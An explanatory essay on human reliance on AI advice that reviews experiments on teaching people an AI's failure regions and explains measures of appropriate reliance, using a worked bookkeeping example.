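# Why knowing where an AI errs often does not change how people rely on it

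## What it is to know where an AI errs, and what should follow from it

AI systems now advise people on many decisions that people still make themselves, such as which diagnosis to enter, whom to interview and whether to grant a loan. In this arrangement, which researchers call AI-assisted decision-making, the system proposes an answer and a person accepts, checks or replaces it. The system's errors are seldom spread evenly across the cases it handles. People who know where the errors are concentrated often do not do what one would expect, which is to be careful there and rely on the system elsewhere. Some keep following it where it errs most, and others start to doubt it everywhere.

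Suppose a bookkeeper uses software that reads each receipt and proposes whether the business may deduct the expense in full, in part or not at all. The software does well on most receipts but badly on those that mix business and private purchases, such as a supermarket receipt with printer paper among the groceries. Mixed receipts are a *failure region*, meaning a kind of case that someone can describe and on which the AI is wrong much more often than usual. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, stress that an AI may still handle some cases in such a region correctly.

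The *error boundary* is the exact line between the receipts the software gets right and those it gets wrong, which "mixed receipts" describes only roughly. The bookkeeper's *mental model* is her own picture of when the software succeeds and fails. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines both as functions. The error boundary takes a case and the AI's answer, and returns true or false depending on whether the answer is correct. The mental model takes only the features the person can see, and returns true or false depending on whether she trusts the AI with the case. These inputs can differ a good deal. A doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the health record omits, while the AI may have more recent test results than the doctor. The AI can therefore be right in one case and wrong in another that looks identical to the person.

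*Reliance* is what the bookkeeper does with a proposal, whether she books it as it stands, checks it or overrides it. *Trust* is her attitude towards the software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that wanting to save time or reduce workload also influences what people do. *Overreliance* means adopting the AI's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. An older literature on automation has a similar pair of terms, misuse and disuse, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats as two forms of inappropriate reliance. It also concedes that real reliance comes in degrees, and that treating it as a simple yes or no only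 keeps the discussion manageable.

Trust can matter to someone who wants correct answers because, according to the abstract of *Trust in automation*, it guides reliance when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding of the machine impractical. Knowing a region where the machine fails provides a small part of that missing understanding, so this knowledge should partly replace trust in deciding when to rely on the machine.

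Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to measure *appropriate reliance*. They use a definition from earlier work that requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who knows only a failure region cannot fully meet the first condition, because she cannot tell which of the AI's answers inside the region are correct. A more usable standard for her is to adopt the AI's output where that gives the better result and set it aside elsewhere.

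### "AI can be wrong", "right 80% of the time", "often wrong on this kind of case"

People who say they know about an AI's errors may mean different things. The bookkeeper may know only that AI can be wrong, which gives her no reason to treat one receipt differently from another. At most, she can be a little warier of all of them.

She may instead know that the software is right on 80% of receipts. She can then compare its accuracy with her own. She should follow the software if she would get 70% right alone, and ignore it if she would get 90% right. But this overall rate only lets her choose one policy for the whole pile of receipts.

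Only a statement that identifies a type of case where the software errs, such as "this software is often wrong on mixed receipts," lets a user follow it on one receipt and doubt it on the next. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) uses the term *behavior description* for details of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases, which developers can show to users.

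In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) uses a bridge to explain why the average is not enough. Its spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is dangerous, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span under her feet averages 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If she can tolerate 6 metres, she would be wrong to cross on the basis of the 5-metre average. Someone who can see the pylons can use the short spans and decline the long ones, so she does better than either average suggests. In Gans's model, a user with a map of where a tool is reliable can benefit even from one that a user without a map should refuse altogether.

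Gans's model is theoretical, with no human participants, and it assumes that users who know where the AI errs will act on that knowledge. The knowledge is hard to acquire in the model, however. Users who must learn from experience learn slowly when tasks vary in many ways at once or when reliability changes abruptly from one task to the next.

### How simple and how consistent an error boundary must be

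In 2019, Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn where an AI errs, using a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommends whether each passing object is defective, and the player either accepts the recommendation or presses a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The experimenters generated the rule for defects at random, so players could get a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, not by becoming good at spotting defects themselves. Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the experimenters excluded the lowest-scoring quarter from the analysis as probable spam.

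Players learned with practice. The gap between their earnings and those of an all-knowing player shrank, and Bansal's dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), reports that it converged to zero for most of them. Their progress was uneven, though. In one worker's game, Marvin erred on every small circle. After a costly mistake, she began to override small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and made another mistake on a red one. Only after about round 45 did she treat all small circles alike. Her early mental model was too narrow. A player's model can also be too broad, so that they distrust all small shapes when Marvin errs only on the circles.

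Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed one rule (objects that are red and square) than when they followed two (red and square, or small and circular). Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

Inconsistent errors harmed workers' decisions more, and the harm depended on where the inconsistency occurred. In three conditions, Marvin erred on 100%, 85% or 70% of objects inside the region and never outside it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over the rounds to 100%, although in the 70% condition Bansal and colleagues also point to many rounds in which Marvin was right and fewer than half of the workers trusted it. In a fourth condition, Marvin erred on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% outside, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

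That last result calls for some caution because the groups were small and some workers may have had little reason to make the effort. Marvin was right on 85% of objects outside the region, so accepting its answer there earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), against 4 cents in the other conditions. Still, the condition in which players did badly is the one most like ordinary use, since few real systems are flawless outside their known weak spots. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

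What users expect beforehand may also make a boundary easier or harder to learn. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for success. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and failures on complex ones (25 cents), although the researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more.

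Their proposed explanation separates *alignment*, meaning whether the boundary falls where the user expected, from *clarity*, meaning how certain the user is about where it falls. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but nobody minds because everybody knows this. The explanation is plausible but untested, because both error patterns were about equally easy to notice, so the experiment varied alignment but hardly varied clarity. The average bid also measures how much people want the tool, not whether they want it for the right tasks.

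### The expected argument, premise by premise

The expectation that knowledge will steer reliance is really an argument with several premises.

1. The description of the failure region is true, and still true of the version in use.
2. The user has learned it.
3. When a case from the region comes up, the user recognises it as one.
4. The user doubts the AI on those cases and not on the others.
5. The user has the means to act on the doubt, including time and attention.
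6. What the user would do instead is better than the AI's answer.

If all six conditions hold, the user will set the AI aside in the region where it errs and follow it elsewhere, and more of the final decisions will be correct. If one fails, the others may not help. A bookkeeper may be able to recite the rule about mixed receipts but still miss the printer paper among the groceries. She may spot it but have too little time to deal with it, with forty receipts left before five o'clock. Or she may have all afternoon but not know the tax rule.

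Judging how well a description captures an AI's errors takes more than one measure. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of whether a failure pattern is worth teaching. *Coverage* is the share of all the AI's errors that fall under the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers among the cases that fit it. Broadening a pattern can raise its coverage but lower its error ratio. For example, "complex problem solving" might cover many errors, but it would also include many cases that the AI handles well.

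They applied the measures to school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, five skills met this threshold and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, from 2024, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of errors. Both models are now obsolete, but a user who had memorised the five warnings for GPT-3.5-turbo would have found at least four of them out of date for GPT-4o.

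Onboarding, or teaching before use, is meant to establish the second premise, but it leaves out much of what affects reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues, drawing on earlier models, list three influences on a person's decision to rely on an AI: how correct they think the AI is, how correct they think they would be themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. A behavior description directly provides information only about the AI's correctness.

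The assembly-line game was designed so that a player who doubted Marvin could always act on that doubt and get a better answer, because the compute button supplied the right one at no charge. Most users have no such button. Stringham and colleagues observe that someone may judge correctly that she should avoid the AI on a problem and then be unable to solve it, in which case a count of correct final answers will not show that she judged correctly. What people know therefore has to be measured separately from what they do.

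### What recognition gains and false alarms cost

A small model shows how much depends on doubting the right cases and leaving the others alone. All the numbers in it are fictitious.

Suppose that 20% of the bookkeeper's receipts are mixed. The software is right on 95% of ordinary receipts and on 40% of mixed ones. The bookkeeper, working alone, is right on 70% of either kind. She follows the software unless she takes a receipt to be mixed, and in that case she decides for herself. Two rates describe her behaviour. The *recognition rate*, *r*, is the share of mixed receipts that she treats as mixed. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of ordinary receipts that she wrongly treats as mixed. *Team accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct, is then:

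Team accuracy = 0.8 × [(1 − *f*) × 0.95 + *f* × 0.70] + 0.2 × [*r* × 0.70 + (1 − *r*) × 0.40]

The first bracket covers ordinary receipts, where each false alarm swaps a 95% chance of being right for a 70% chance. The second covers mixed receipts, where each recognition swaps 40% for 70%. Multiplied out, the formula becomes:

Team accuracy = 0.84 + 0.06*r* − 0.20*f*

| Behaviour | *r* | *f* | Team accuracy |
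|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Uses the knowledge perfectly | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Recognises half, no false alarms | 0.5 | 0 | 87% |
| Recognises half, some false alarms | 0.5 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Recognises most, many false alarms | 0.8 | 0.4 | 80.8% |
| Distrusts the software everywhere | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Knowing the region can raise the bookkeeper's accuracy by at most six percentage points here. If she knew only the software's average, 84%, she would compare it with her own 70%, follow it every time and score 84%. Knowing the region helps her beat that score only if 0.06*r* exceeds 0.20*f*, so *f* must be below 0.3*r*. If she recognises every mixed receipt, she must mistake fewer than 30% of the ordinary ones for mixed. If she recognises half, the limit drops to 15%.

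The limit is strict mainly because ordinary receipts far outnumber mixed ones. Of every 1,000 receipts, 800 are ordinary and 200 are mixed. Recognising a mixed receipt raises accuracy on it by 30 points, while a false alarm on an ordinary one lowers accuracy by 25. Recognising all 200 mixed receipts therefore gains 60 correct decisions on average, but 240 false alarms cancel that gain. If a bookkeeper's new knowledge makes her equally suspicious of every receipt, *r* and *f* rise together, and her accuracy falls as her suspicion grows.

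Both faults from the assembly-line game affect the formula, since a mental model that is too narrow lowers *r* and one that is too broad raises *f*. The example is also generous, because 120 of the software's 160 errors in 1,000 receipts fall on mixed receipts. That is a coverage of 75%, twice what the five mathematics skills together reached for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Even the bookkeeper who uses her knowledge perfectly will set aside 80 correct proposals, because the software is right on 80 of the 200 mixed receipts and she cannot tell which. Someone scoring each proposal separately could count those 80 as underreliance. But she is right to set aside all 200, since she gets 140 right on average by deciding for herself and would get only 80 right by following the software.

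## Experiments that taught people an AI's failure regions

The bookkeeper's example assumes values for *r* and *f*. To find out what real people do, researchers have to give them knowledge of an AI's failures and watch how they use its answers. Three experiments did this. In one, people worked out an AI's weak topics from examples. In another, they took lessons built around rules that an algorithm had written. In the third, the screen showed the AI's accuracy beside every case in a failure region. The participants were all crowdworkers, like the players of the assembly-line game. The AIs were simulations or models that are now obsolete, so the results are evidence about people, not about today's systems.

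### Working out weak topics from examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, asked people questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, such as which of two films came out first. The researchers deleted one supporting sentence from each pair, so the answer was always in the text but readers could not always be sure of it. The AI worked from the full text. Participants could answer themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. They could not see the AI's answer before choosing, so they had to decide based on what they knew about the AI.

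The researchers first looked for failure regions in a real question-answering model from 2020, but they found only a few small ones, so they simulated an AI instead. Its questions covered eleven topics, including plants, films, soccer and politics, and it was either always right or always wrong on each topic. Participants who knew the bad topics could therefore tell exactly when the AI would be wrong. The boundary between its successes and failures was as clear as the clearest one in the assembly-line game.

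The researchers chose the teaching examples using a theory of how people learn from them. They assumed that a person starts with some habit about when to hand a question to the AI. After studying an example, she applies its lesson to any later question that seems similar enough and follows her habit for the rest. She may judge the range of questions a lesson covers well or badly. An algorithm picks the examples one at a time, each time looking for the example and range that would most reduce the learner's errors, provided the same advice (hand over, or answer yourself) is right for every question in that range.

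The researchers proved that this method does reasonably well for a learner who fits the theory. If *L*(∅) is her loss (her total error) without teaching, *L*(*D*\*) her loss after the best possible set of examples, and *L*(*D*) her loss after the set that the algorithm picks, then:

*L*(*D*) ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × *L*(*D*\*) + (1/*e*) × *L*(∅)

The algorithm's examples are guaranteed to deliver at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would, but only if the learner judges exactly how far each lesson applies. In one set of computer simulations, learners who did so ended up 6.4 percentage points short of perfect choices after 30 examples. Learners who misjudged how far the lessons applied fell 9.7 points short, and learners with no teaching fell 16.7 points short.

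The human participants studied nine examples. For each one, they answered the question themselves or handed it to the AI, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's. They next saw two similar questions, one where the same lesson applied and one just outside the region where it applied, along with ten words typical of that region ("shrubs", "species" and "flower" for plants). They finished each example by writing a rule in their own words. These rules stayed on the screen during the test, which had 15 further questions and no feedback.

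The correct rule always had the form "the AI is good (or bad) at this topic". The researchers read all 50 participants' rules without knowing how each participant had scored. Twenty-five participants had written accurate rules, such as "The AI is not good at answering questions about plants." Another 14 had written rules that were too narrow (comparing release dates, when the topic was films), too broad (the AI is good at "people", when the topic was musicians) or needlessly complex (theories about cities, numbers and repeated words). The remaining 11 had written statements that gave no guidance, such as "AI omitted important terms".

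Half of the participants did not learn the AI's error boundary, though one short sentence per topic is enough to state it. In a second group of 50, who were taught differently, only 14 wrote accurate rules. They studied examples that the researchers had picked with LIME, a method for showing which words most influenced a model's output. They saw more examples than the first group (18, of which they solved nine) but no contrasting questions or typical words.

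A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. They scored 57.6 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and the people who had studied the nine examples scored 58.2. The lessons may still have helped, since the taught group did about as well without seeing the AI's answer. Within the taught group, people with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the others 53.5, a statistically significant difference.

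Most of the nine-point difference came from questions that participants answered themselves, where those with accurate rules scored 73.9 and the others 60.6. On questions they handed to the AI, the scores were 53.4 and 50.0. Knowledge of the AI may not explain the difference, because participants were not randomly assigned to write accurate rules, and someone who writes a careful rule may also read a paragraph carefully.

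Participants with accurate rules scored 53.4, only a little better than chance. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so a participant who handed over questions at random would have scored about 46.7 on them, while one who applied accurate rules without error would have scored close to 100. Those with accurate rules handed over about 8 questions each, of which the AI got roughly 4.3 right and 3.7 wrong. They therefore kept back just over half of the questions on which the AI failed (*r* ≈ 0.53) and about two-fifths of those it would have answered correctly (*f* ≈ 0.39).

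Gaps in the teaching explain little of this. Two of the eleven topics never came up in the nine examples, but even on the topics that did, the taught group as a whole scored only 51.4 on the questions it handed over. Mozannar and colleagues concluded that people may misapply a rule even when they know it and have it in front of them. Some may have had trouble sorting the questions by topic. One question mentioned a film about a golfer, for example, which could count as film or sport. Others may have sorted a question correctly and handed it over anyway. The scores do not distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

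### Lessons built on rules that an algorithm wrote

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used real models and described their failure regions to participants, whereas the Wikipedia experiment used an artificial boundary and left people to put it into words. In the main task, participants judged whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. The AI was an object detector based on a 2015 design. Participants saw its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it had found.

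To learn how people already used the AI, the researchers first had twenty-five participants judge images alone and then with its help. They used 400 of these cases to train a statistical model to estimate, for every image in the collection, what a person would answer and whether they would use the AI. They also converted each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. An algorithm then searched the embeddings for groups of similar images on which people would gain most by changing how they used the AI. Some of these groups were failure regions, where people should stop following the AI, while in others the AI was better than people and they should follow it more.

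The language model GPT-3.5 then summarised what set each neighbourhood apart, using captions of 15 images from inside it and 5 from outside. The algorithm next looked for counterexamples: the outside image that most resembled the summary and the inside image that least resembled it. GPT-3.5 revised the summary to account for them. In the researchers' example, the neighbourhood consists of images of highways at night without cars. The first summary includes the highway, the night and the weather, but not the empty road. After two revisions, it describes a clear and uncongested highway at night.

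The ten descriptions in the actual lessons were often much vaguer. One reads "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage". Another covers outdoor scenes by day or night with several cars, traffic lights and signs. Almost any photograph taken from a car would match these, so they could not help a user decide when to follow the AI. A few were narrower, such as one that covers mostly highways at night in clear weather.

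In each lesson, participants saw an image from the region along with the AI's answer, then made their own judgment. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they read that the image belonged to a larger region. They saw a description of that region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of both people and the AI, and more images. After the last lesson, they repeated every lesson they had got wrong.

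The researchers also tried the method on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5-turbo answered the questions and explained each answer in a sentence. The researchers chose five subjects on which it did significantly better than its average, five on which it did worse and four in between. Each group had about 50 people, and each condition had 20 test images or 15 test questions.

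| Who decided, and with what help | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% | not tested |
| People with the AI and a recommendation on each case in a region, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
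| People with the AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

With traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, a statistically significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.042). People also decided faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

It is less certain what they had learned. The simpler lessons consisted only of practice images with feedback, drawn from regions that another algorithm had found, and they did not raise accuracy significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that the gain came from insight into the regions, not just practice. But they did not report a test of the full lessons against the simpler ones, and a gap of 2.2 points between two groups of this size could easily be chance. Their simulations also give reason for doubt. A simulated person who was right on 80% of images by herself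 and followed the advice for ten regions exactly reached 82.2%. The real participants did slightly better, although the descriptions they were given often fitted almost any street, so they may have learned something useful from the images and feedback that the rules did not contain.

Participants pressed the "Use AI Answer" button on 16.5% of images without lessons and on 25.5% after them. Button presses miss much of people's reliance on the AI, because someone who agrees with it can also click "yes" or "no" herself. The researchers also did not report presses separately for images inside and outside the regions where the AI was weak. The lessons improved people's decisions, but it is unknown whether they made people doubt the AI in those regions.

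With exam questions, the lessons made little difference. Accuracy was 75.0% without them and 74.4% after them, and participants pressed the button on 40.0% and 40.6% of questions. At face value, people seem to have learned where the AI errs and carried on as before.

The comparison group, however, also had information about where the AI erred, because every participant, with or without lessons, first read an introductory card about it. According to the paper's appendix, the card gave the accuracy of the AI and of people, both on average and by subgroup. It highlighted the subgroups on which the AI's accuracy differed significantly from its average, which for the road images might be night, rain or highways. The MIT News article *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* also reports that some participants saw only this card, with the AI's performance on broad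 categories.

The natural subgroups of the exam questions are their subjects, and the researchers deliberately included ten on which GPT-3.5-turbo was unusually strong or weak. Most of the regions that the algorithm found were also subjects, such as marketing, sociology or anatomy. If the exam card followed the same rule as the road card, the "untaught" participants had already read which subjects to be careful with, so the experiment compared more teaching with less. It doesn't measure the effect of the card itself. Likewise, the gain with traffic lights was in addition to whatever people had learned from their card.

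There are other possible reasons, though two of those attributed to the researchers conflict. In the paper, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations were convincing, which would make its errors harder to spot. According to MIT News, they thought the explanations conveyed whether to trust an answer, which would make errors easier to spot and the lessons unnecessary. The paper also points to the wide performance gap between the AI and people, who scored only 52.8% alone and therefore often had no better answer to give. Stringham and colleagues later found that the algorithm missed known failure patterns in such questions.

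The effect of the recommendations is also uncertain. Some participants saw advice to rely on the AI or ignore it when a case fell in one of the regions. On exam questions, those who saw this advice without the lessons were 69.8% accurate, about five points below the comparison group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.101, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendations did harm. MIT News nevertheless reports that people performed worse with recommendations alone. With traffic lights, people who saw only recommendations scored higher than the comparison group (81.4% against 77.2%), but that difference was not significant either.

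Some of the recommendations were also poor. A screenshot in the paper shows a question about which of four things a child is likely to inherit from his father. GPT-3.5-turbo chooses a tooth gap over a favourite colour, a sense of fun and a liking for dogs. The answer is obviously right, but the recommendation on the screen is to ignore the AI because it is often wrong on "various questions on different topics", so a participant who disregarded that advice was using good judgement.

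### Showing the AI's accuracy beside the case

Attaching information about an AI's errors to the case itself might help when people write bad rules, receive vague ones or fail to see when a rule applies. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* reports an experiment on this approach with 225 people and three tasks. In each task, one group of 25 classified 30 cases alone, a second classified them with an AI, and a third had the AI and a behavior description on ten of the cases. The third group did not need to remember anything or recognise a failure region.

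The AI was a mock-up whose outputs the researchers had fixed in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases in one flagged group, and 1 of 5 in the other.

| Task | Flagged group, AI 40% accurate | Flagged group, AI 20% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Classify satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
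| Identify birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

For reviews, the descriptions gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case. For satellite images and birds, they gave the percentage of the time the AI confused the two classes. The flagged groups contained seven of the AI's eight errors, so the descriptions were far more informative than anything a user of a real system is likely to get. Participants also heard at the start that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of their cases. The researchers chose this mismatch because a session with a true 90% accuracy would have been too long. The mismatch was the same for both groups that had the AI.

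People who had the AI and the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI in any of the tasks. The results for reviews and birds still suggest some benefit from the descriptions. In those tasks, people who had both beat people who had neither, by about 14 and 8 percentage points, while people who had only the AI did not. With satellite images, the three groups did not differ. People got about 90% of those right by themselves and could spot the AI's errors without help.

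People with descriptions corrected significantly more errors than people with the AI alone in only one of the six flagged groups, the woodpeckers. People without any AI could tell the two woodpeckers apart, but people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions did significantly worse. The descriptions brought accuracy back up by undoing the AI's harm rather than teaching anyone to recognise a woodpecker.

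The result for reviews is the most puzzling, because participants could have acted on the description without any skill in spotting fakes. Each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, a participant who always gave the opposite answer would be right on 80% of them. The same policy would yield 60% on the short reviews. People working alone got only 56% of all reviews right, so reversing the AI's answers would have served them better than their own judgement on the reviews with many exclamation marks. Yet accuracy on the flagged reviews did not differ significantly between the groups of participants. The researchers suggest that the descriptions were not "actionable" enough and that participants did not know whether to override the AI. Participants had the figures they needed on the screen, but perhaps few people think of a bad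 adviser's answer as evidence for the opposite. With five reviews in each flagged group and about 25 people, a modest change could also have gone undetected.

### Changes outside the flagged cases

The researchers had expected the descriptions to work by helping people correct errors on the flagged cases. They came to think the more consistent effect was that people followed the AI more on the 20 cases without a description. Their explanation is that an AI whose errors are confined to a few known groups seems more dependable on everything else. If so, a warning about short reviews would also lead people to trust the AI more on long ones.

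This would matter for the bookkeeper's formula, which assumes that someone who doesn't know the failure region always follows the software. Real people sometimes overrule good advice even when nobody has warned them, so their *f* starts above zero, and a well-placed warning could lower it.

The evidence for such an effect is suggestive at best. On unflagged reviews, people with the AI and descriptions were about 20 points more accurate than people without the AI, while people with only the AI were about 13 points more accurate. On unflagged satellite images, the advantages were about 5 and 4 points. In all three tasks, both groups with the AI clearly beat the group without it on unflagged cases, but the two did not differ significantly. Participants with descriptions also did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or helpful, and were no more eager to use it again.

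Among people given descriptions, accuracy rose over the 30 cases by an average of 0.62 percentage points per review and 0.31 per bird, or about 18 and 9 points over the session. Both trends were significant, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. On the reviews, the two groups that had the AI started at similar accuracy, and the people with descriptions learned to use them only as they went along. Since the descriptions made no measurable difference on flagged reviews, these people may mainly have been learning to follow the AI on the others.

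*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* also concludes that people improved more quickly with descriptions. Its bird results do not support this, because people who had the AI but no descriptions improved at a similar rate. Some of them evidently found the failure region themselves. One remarked that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but might miss the subtype, which describes both flagged groups. In the bird task, people with descriptions were more accurate from the beginning. With satellite images, they started out much more accurate than people without an AI, who had caught up by the end.

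The three experiments gave mixed results on whether knowing an AI's failure regions changes how people rely on it. In the woodpecker experiment, people changed their answers on the birds that the warning named. In the Wikipedia experiment, the knowledge largely failed to change reliance, even though the boundary was perfect and the rules were on the screen. With hotel reviews, any change was mainly on cases that the warnings did not mention. Only the Wikipedia experiment systematically examined what each participant had learned, so the unchanged scores on exam questions could mean that people never learned the regions, that they learned them but did not act on them, or that they had already read enough on the card.

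## Measuring knowledge and reliance separately

The unchanged exam scores in Mozannar and colleagues' experiment are hard to interpret because team accuracy depends on what people know about the AI, what they do with its answers, and how good their own answers are.

Four bookkeepers could each get 84% of their receipts right for different reasons. One does not know that the software often gets mixed receipts wrong, and always follows it. Another knows this and spots every mixed receipt, but follows the software anyway. A third overrides the software only on the mixed receipts, but gets just 40% of them right, which is no better than the software. The last spots half of the mixed receipts and wrongly doubts 15% of the ordinary ones. An experimenter who saw only the scores could not tell which bookkeepers need to learn about the software or about tax law.

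Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for team accuracy in tasks with two possible answers. Let *h* be the person's accuracy alone and *a* the AI's. The hit rate, HR, is how often she adopts the AI's answer when it is right and hers is wrong. The false-alarm rate, FAR, is how often she adopts it when it is wrong and hers is right. (This is a different rate from *f*, which concerns mistaking ordinary cases for cases in the failure region.) If her errors are independent of the AI's, and she never changes an answer that the AI shares, then:

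Team accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*) × *a* × HR

Only HR and FAR describe how she treats the advice, and their effect on team accuracy depends on her own skill. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a lesson raises her HR from 50% to 75%. Team accuracy rises by 10 points if she is right 50% of the time on her own, but by only 2 points if she is right 90% of the time. The same change in reliance could therefore look like a success in one group and a failure in another.

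### Working one set of decisions through the measures

Suppose a bookkeeper uses software to help decide whether each of 20 receipts is deductible. For each receipt, she predicts whether the software will be right, writes down her own answer, sees the software's answer and then gives her final answer.

| Her first answer | Software's proposal | Her final answer | Receipts | Of these, she predicted a software error on |
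|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 1 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of the common measures. Two of them, *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) and *relative self-reliance* (RSR), come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023). *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

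| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Correct predictions about the software ÷ all receipts | 16/20 = 80% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the software's ÷ all receipts | 17/20 = 85% |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the software's answer ÷ receipts on which they first disagreed | 6/9 = 67% |
| RAIR | Changes to a correct proposal ÷ receipts on which she was wrong and the software right | 3/4 = 75% |
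| RSR | Correct first answers kept ÷ receipts on which she was right and the software wrong | 2/5 = 40% |
| Team accuracy | Correct final answers ÷ all receipts | 14/20 = 70% |

Her team accuracy is the same as she would have scored alone, because following the software's advice corrected three of her errors and introduced three new ones. The agreement fraction overstates her reliance, because on 11 of the 17 receipts where she agreed with the software, she had given the same answer before seeing its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise measures of agreement for this reason. The switch fraction leaves out those 11 receipts but counts helpful and harmful switches alike. RAIR and RSR separate them, and show that she is good at accepting correct advice and bad at rejecting wrong advice.

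Her prediction accuracy of 80% should be compared with the 65% that someone would score by always expecting the software to be right, and also with her own decisions. On five receipts, she was right and the software was wrong. She predicted the software's error on four of them, yet on two of those four she replaced her correct answer with the software's. An experimenter can find such cases only by recording knowledge and reliance for the same person on the same receipts.

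Researchers use different names for these outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three schemes. A person who starts out wrong and switches to a correct proposal shows "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. If studies published counts for each row of the first table, readers could apply whichever scheme they prefer.

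### Telling good advice from bad, or just taking less of it

A person can raise her RSR by rejecting more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates this tendency from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. In a task with two possible answers, the hit rate in their formula equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR.

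The theory uses a function *z* that converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 25% becomes −0.67. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is how well the person tells correct advice from incorrect advice. *Bias*, written *c*, is her general tendency to reject or accept it:

*d*′ = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

A *d*′ of zero means the bookkeeper accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. A negative *c* means she leans towards accepting advice, and a positive *c* means she leans towards rejecting it. Her hit rate is 75% and her false-alarm rate is 60%, so her *d*′ is 0.42 and her *c* is −0.46.

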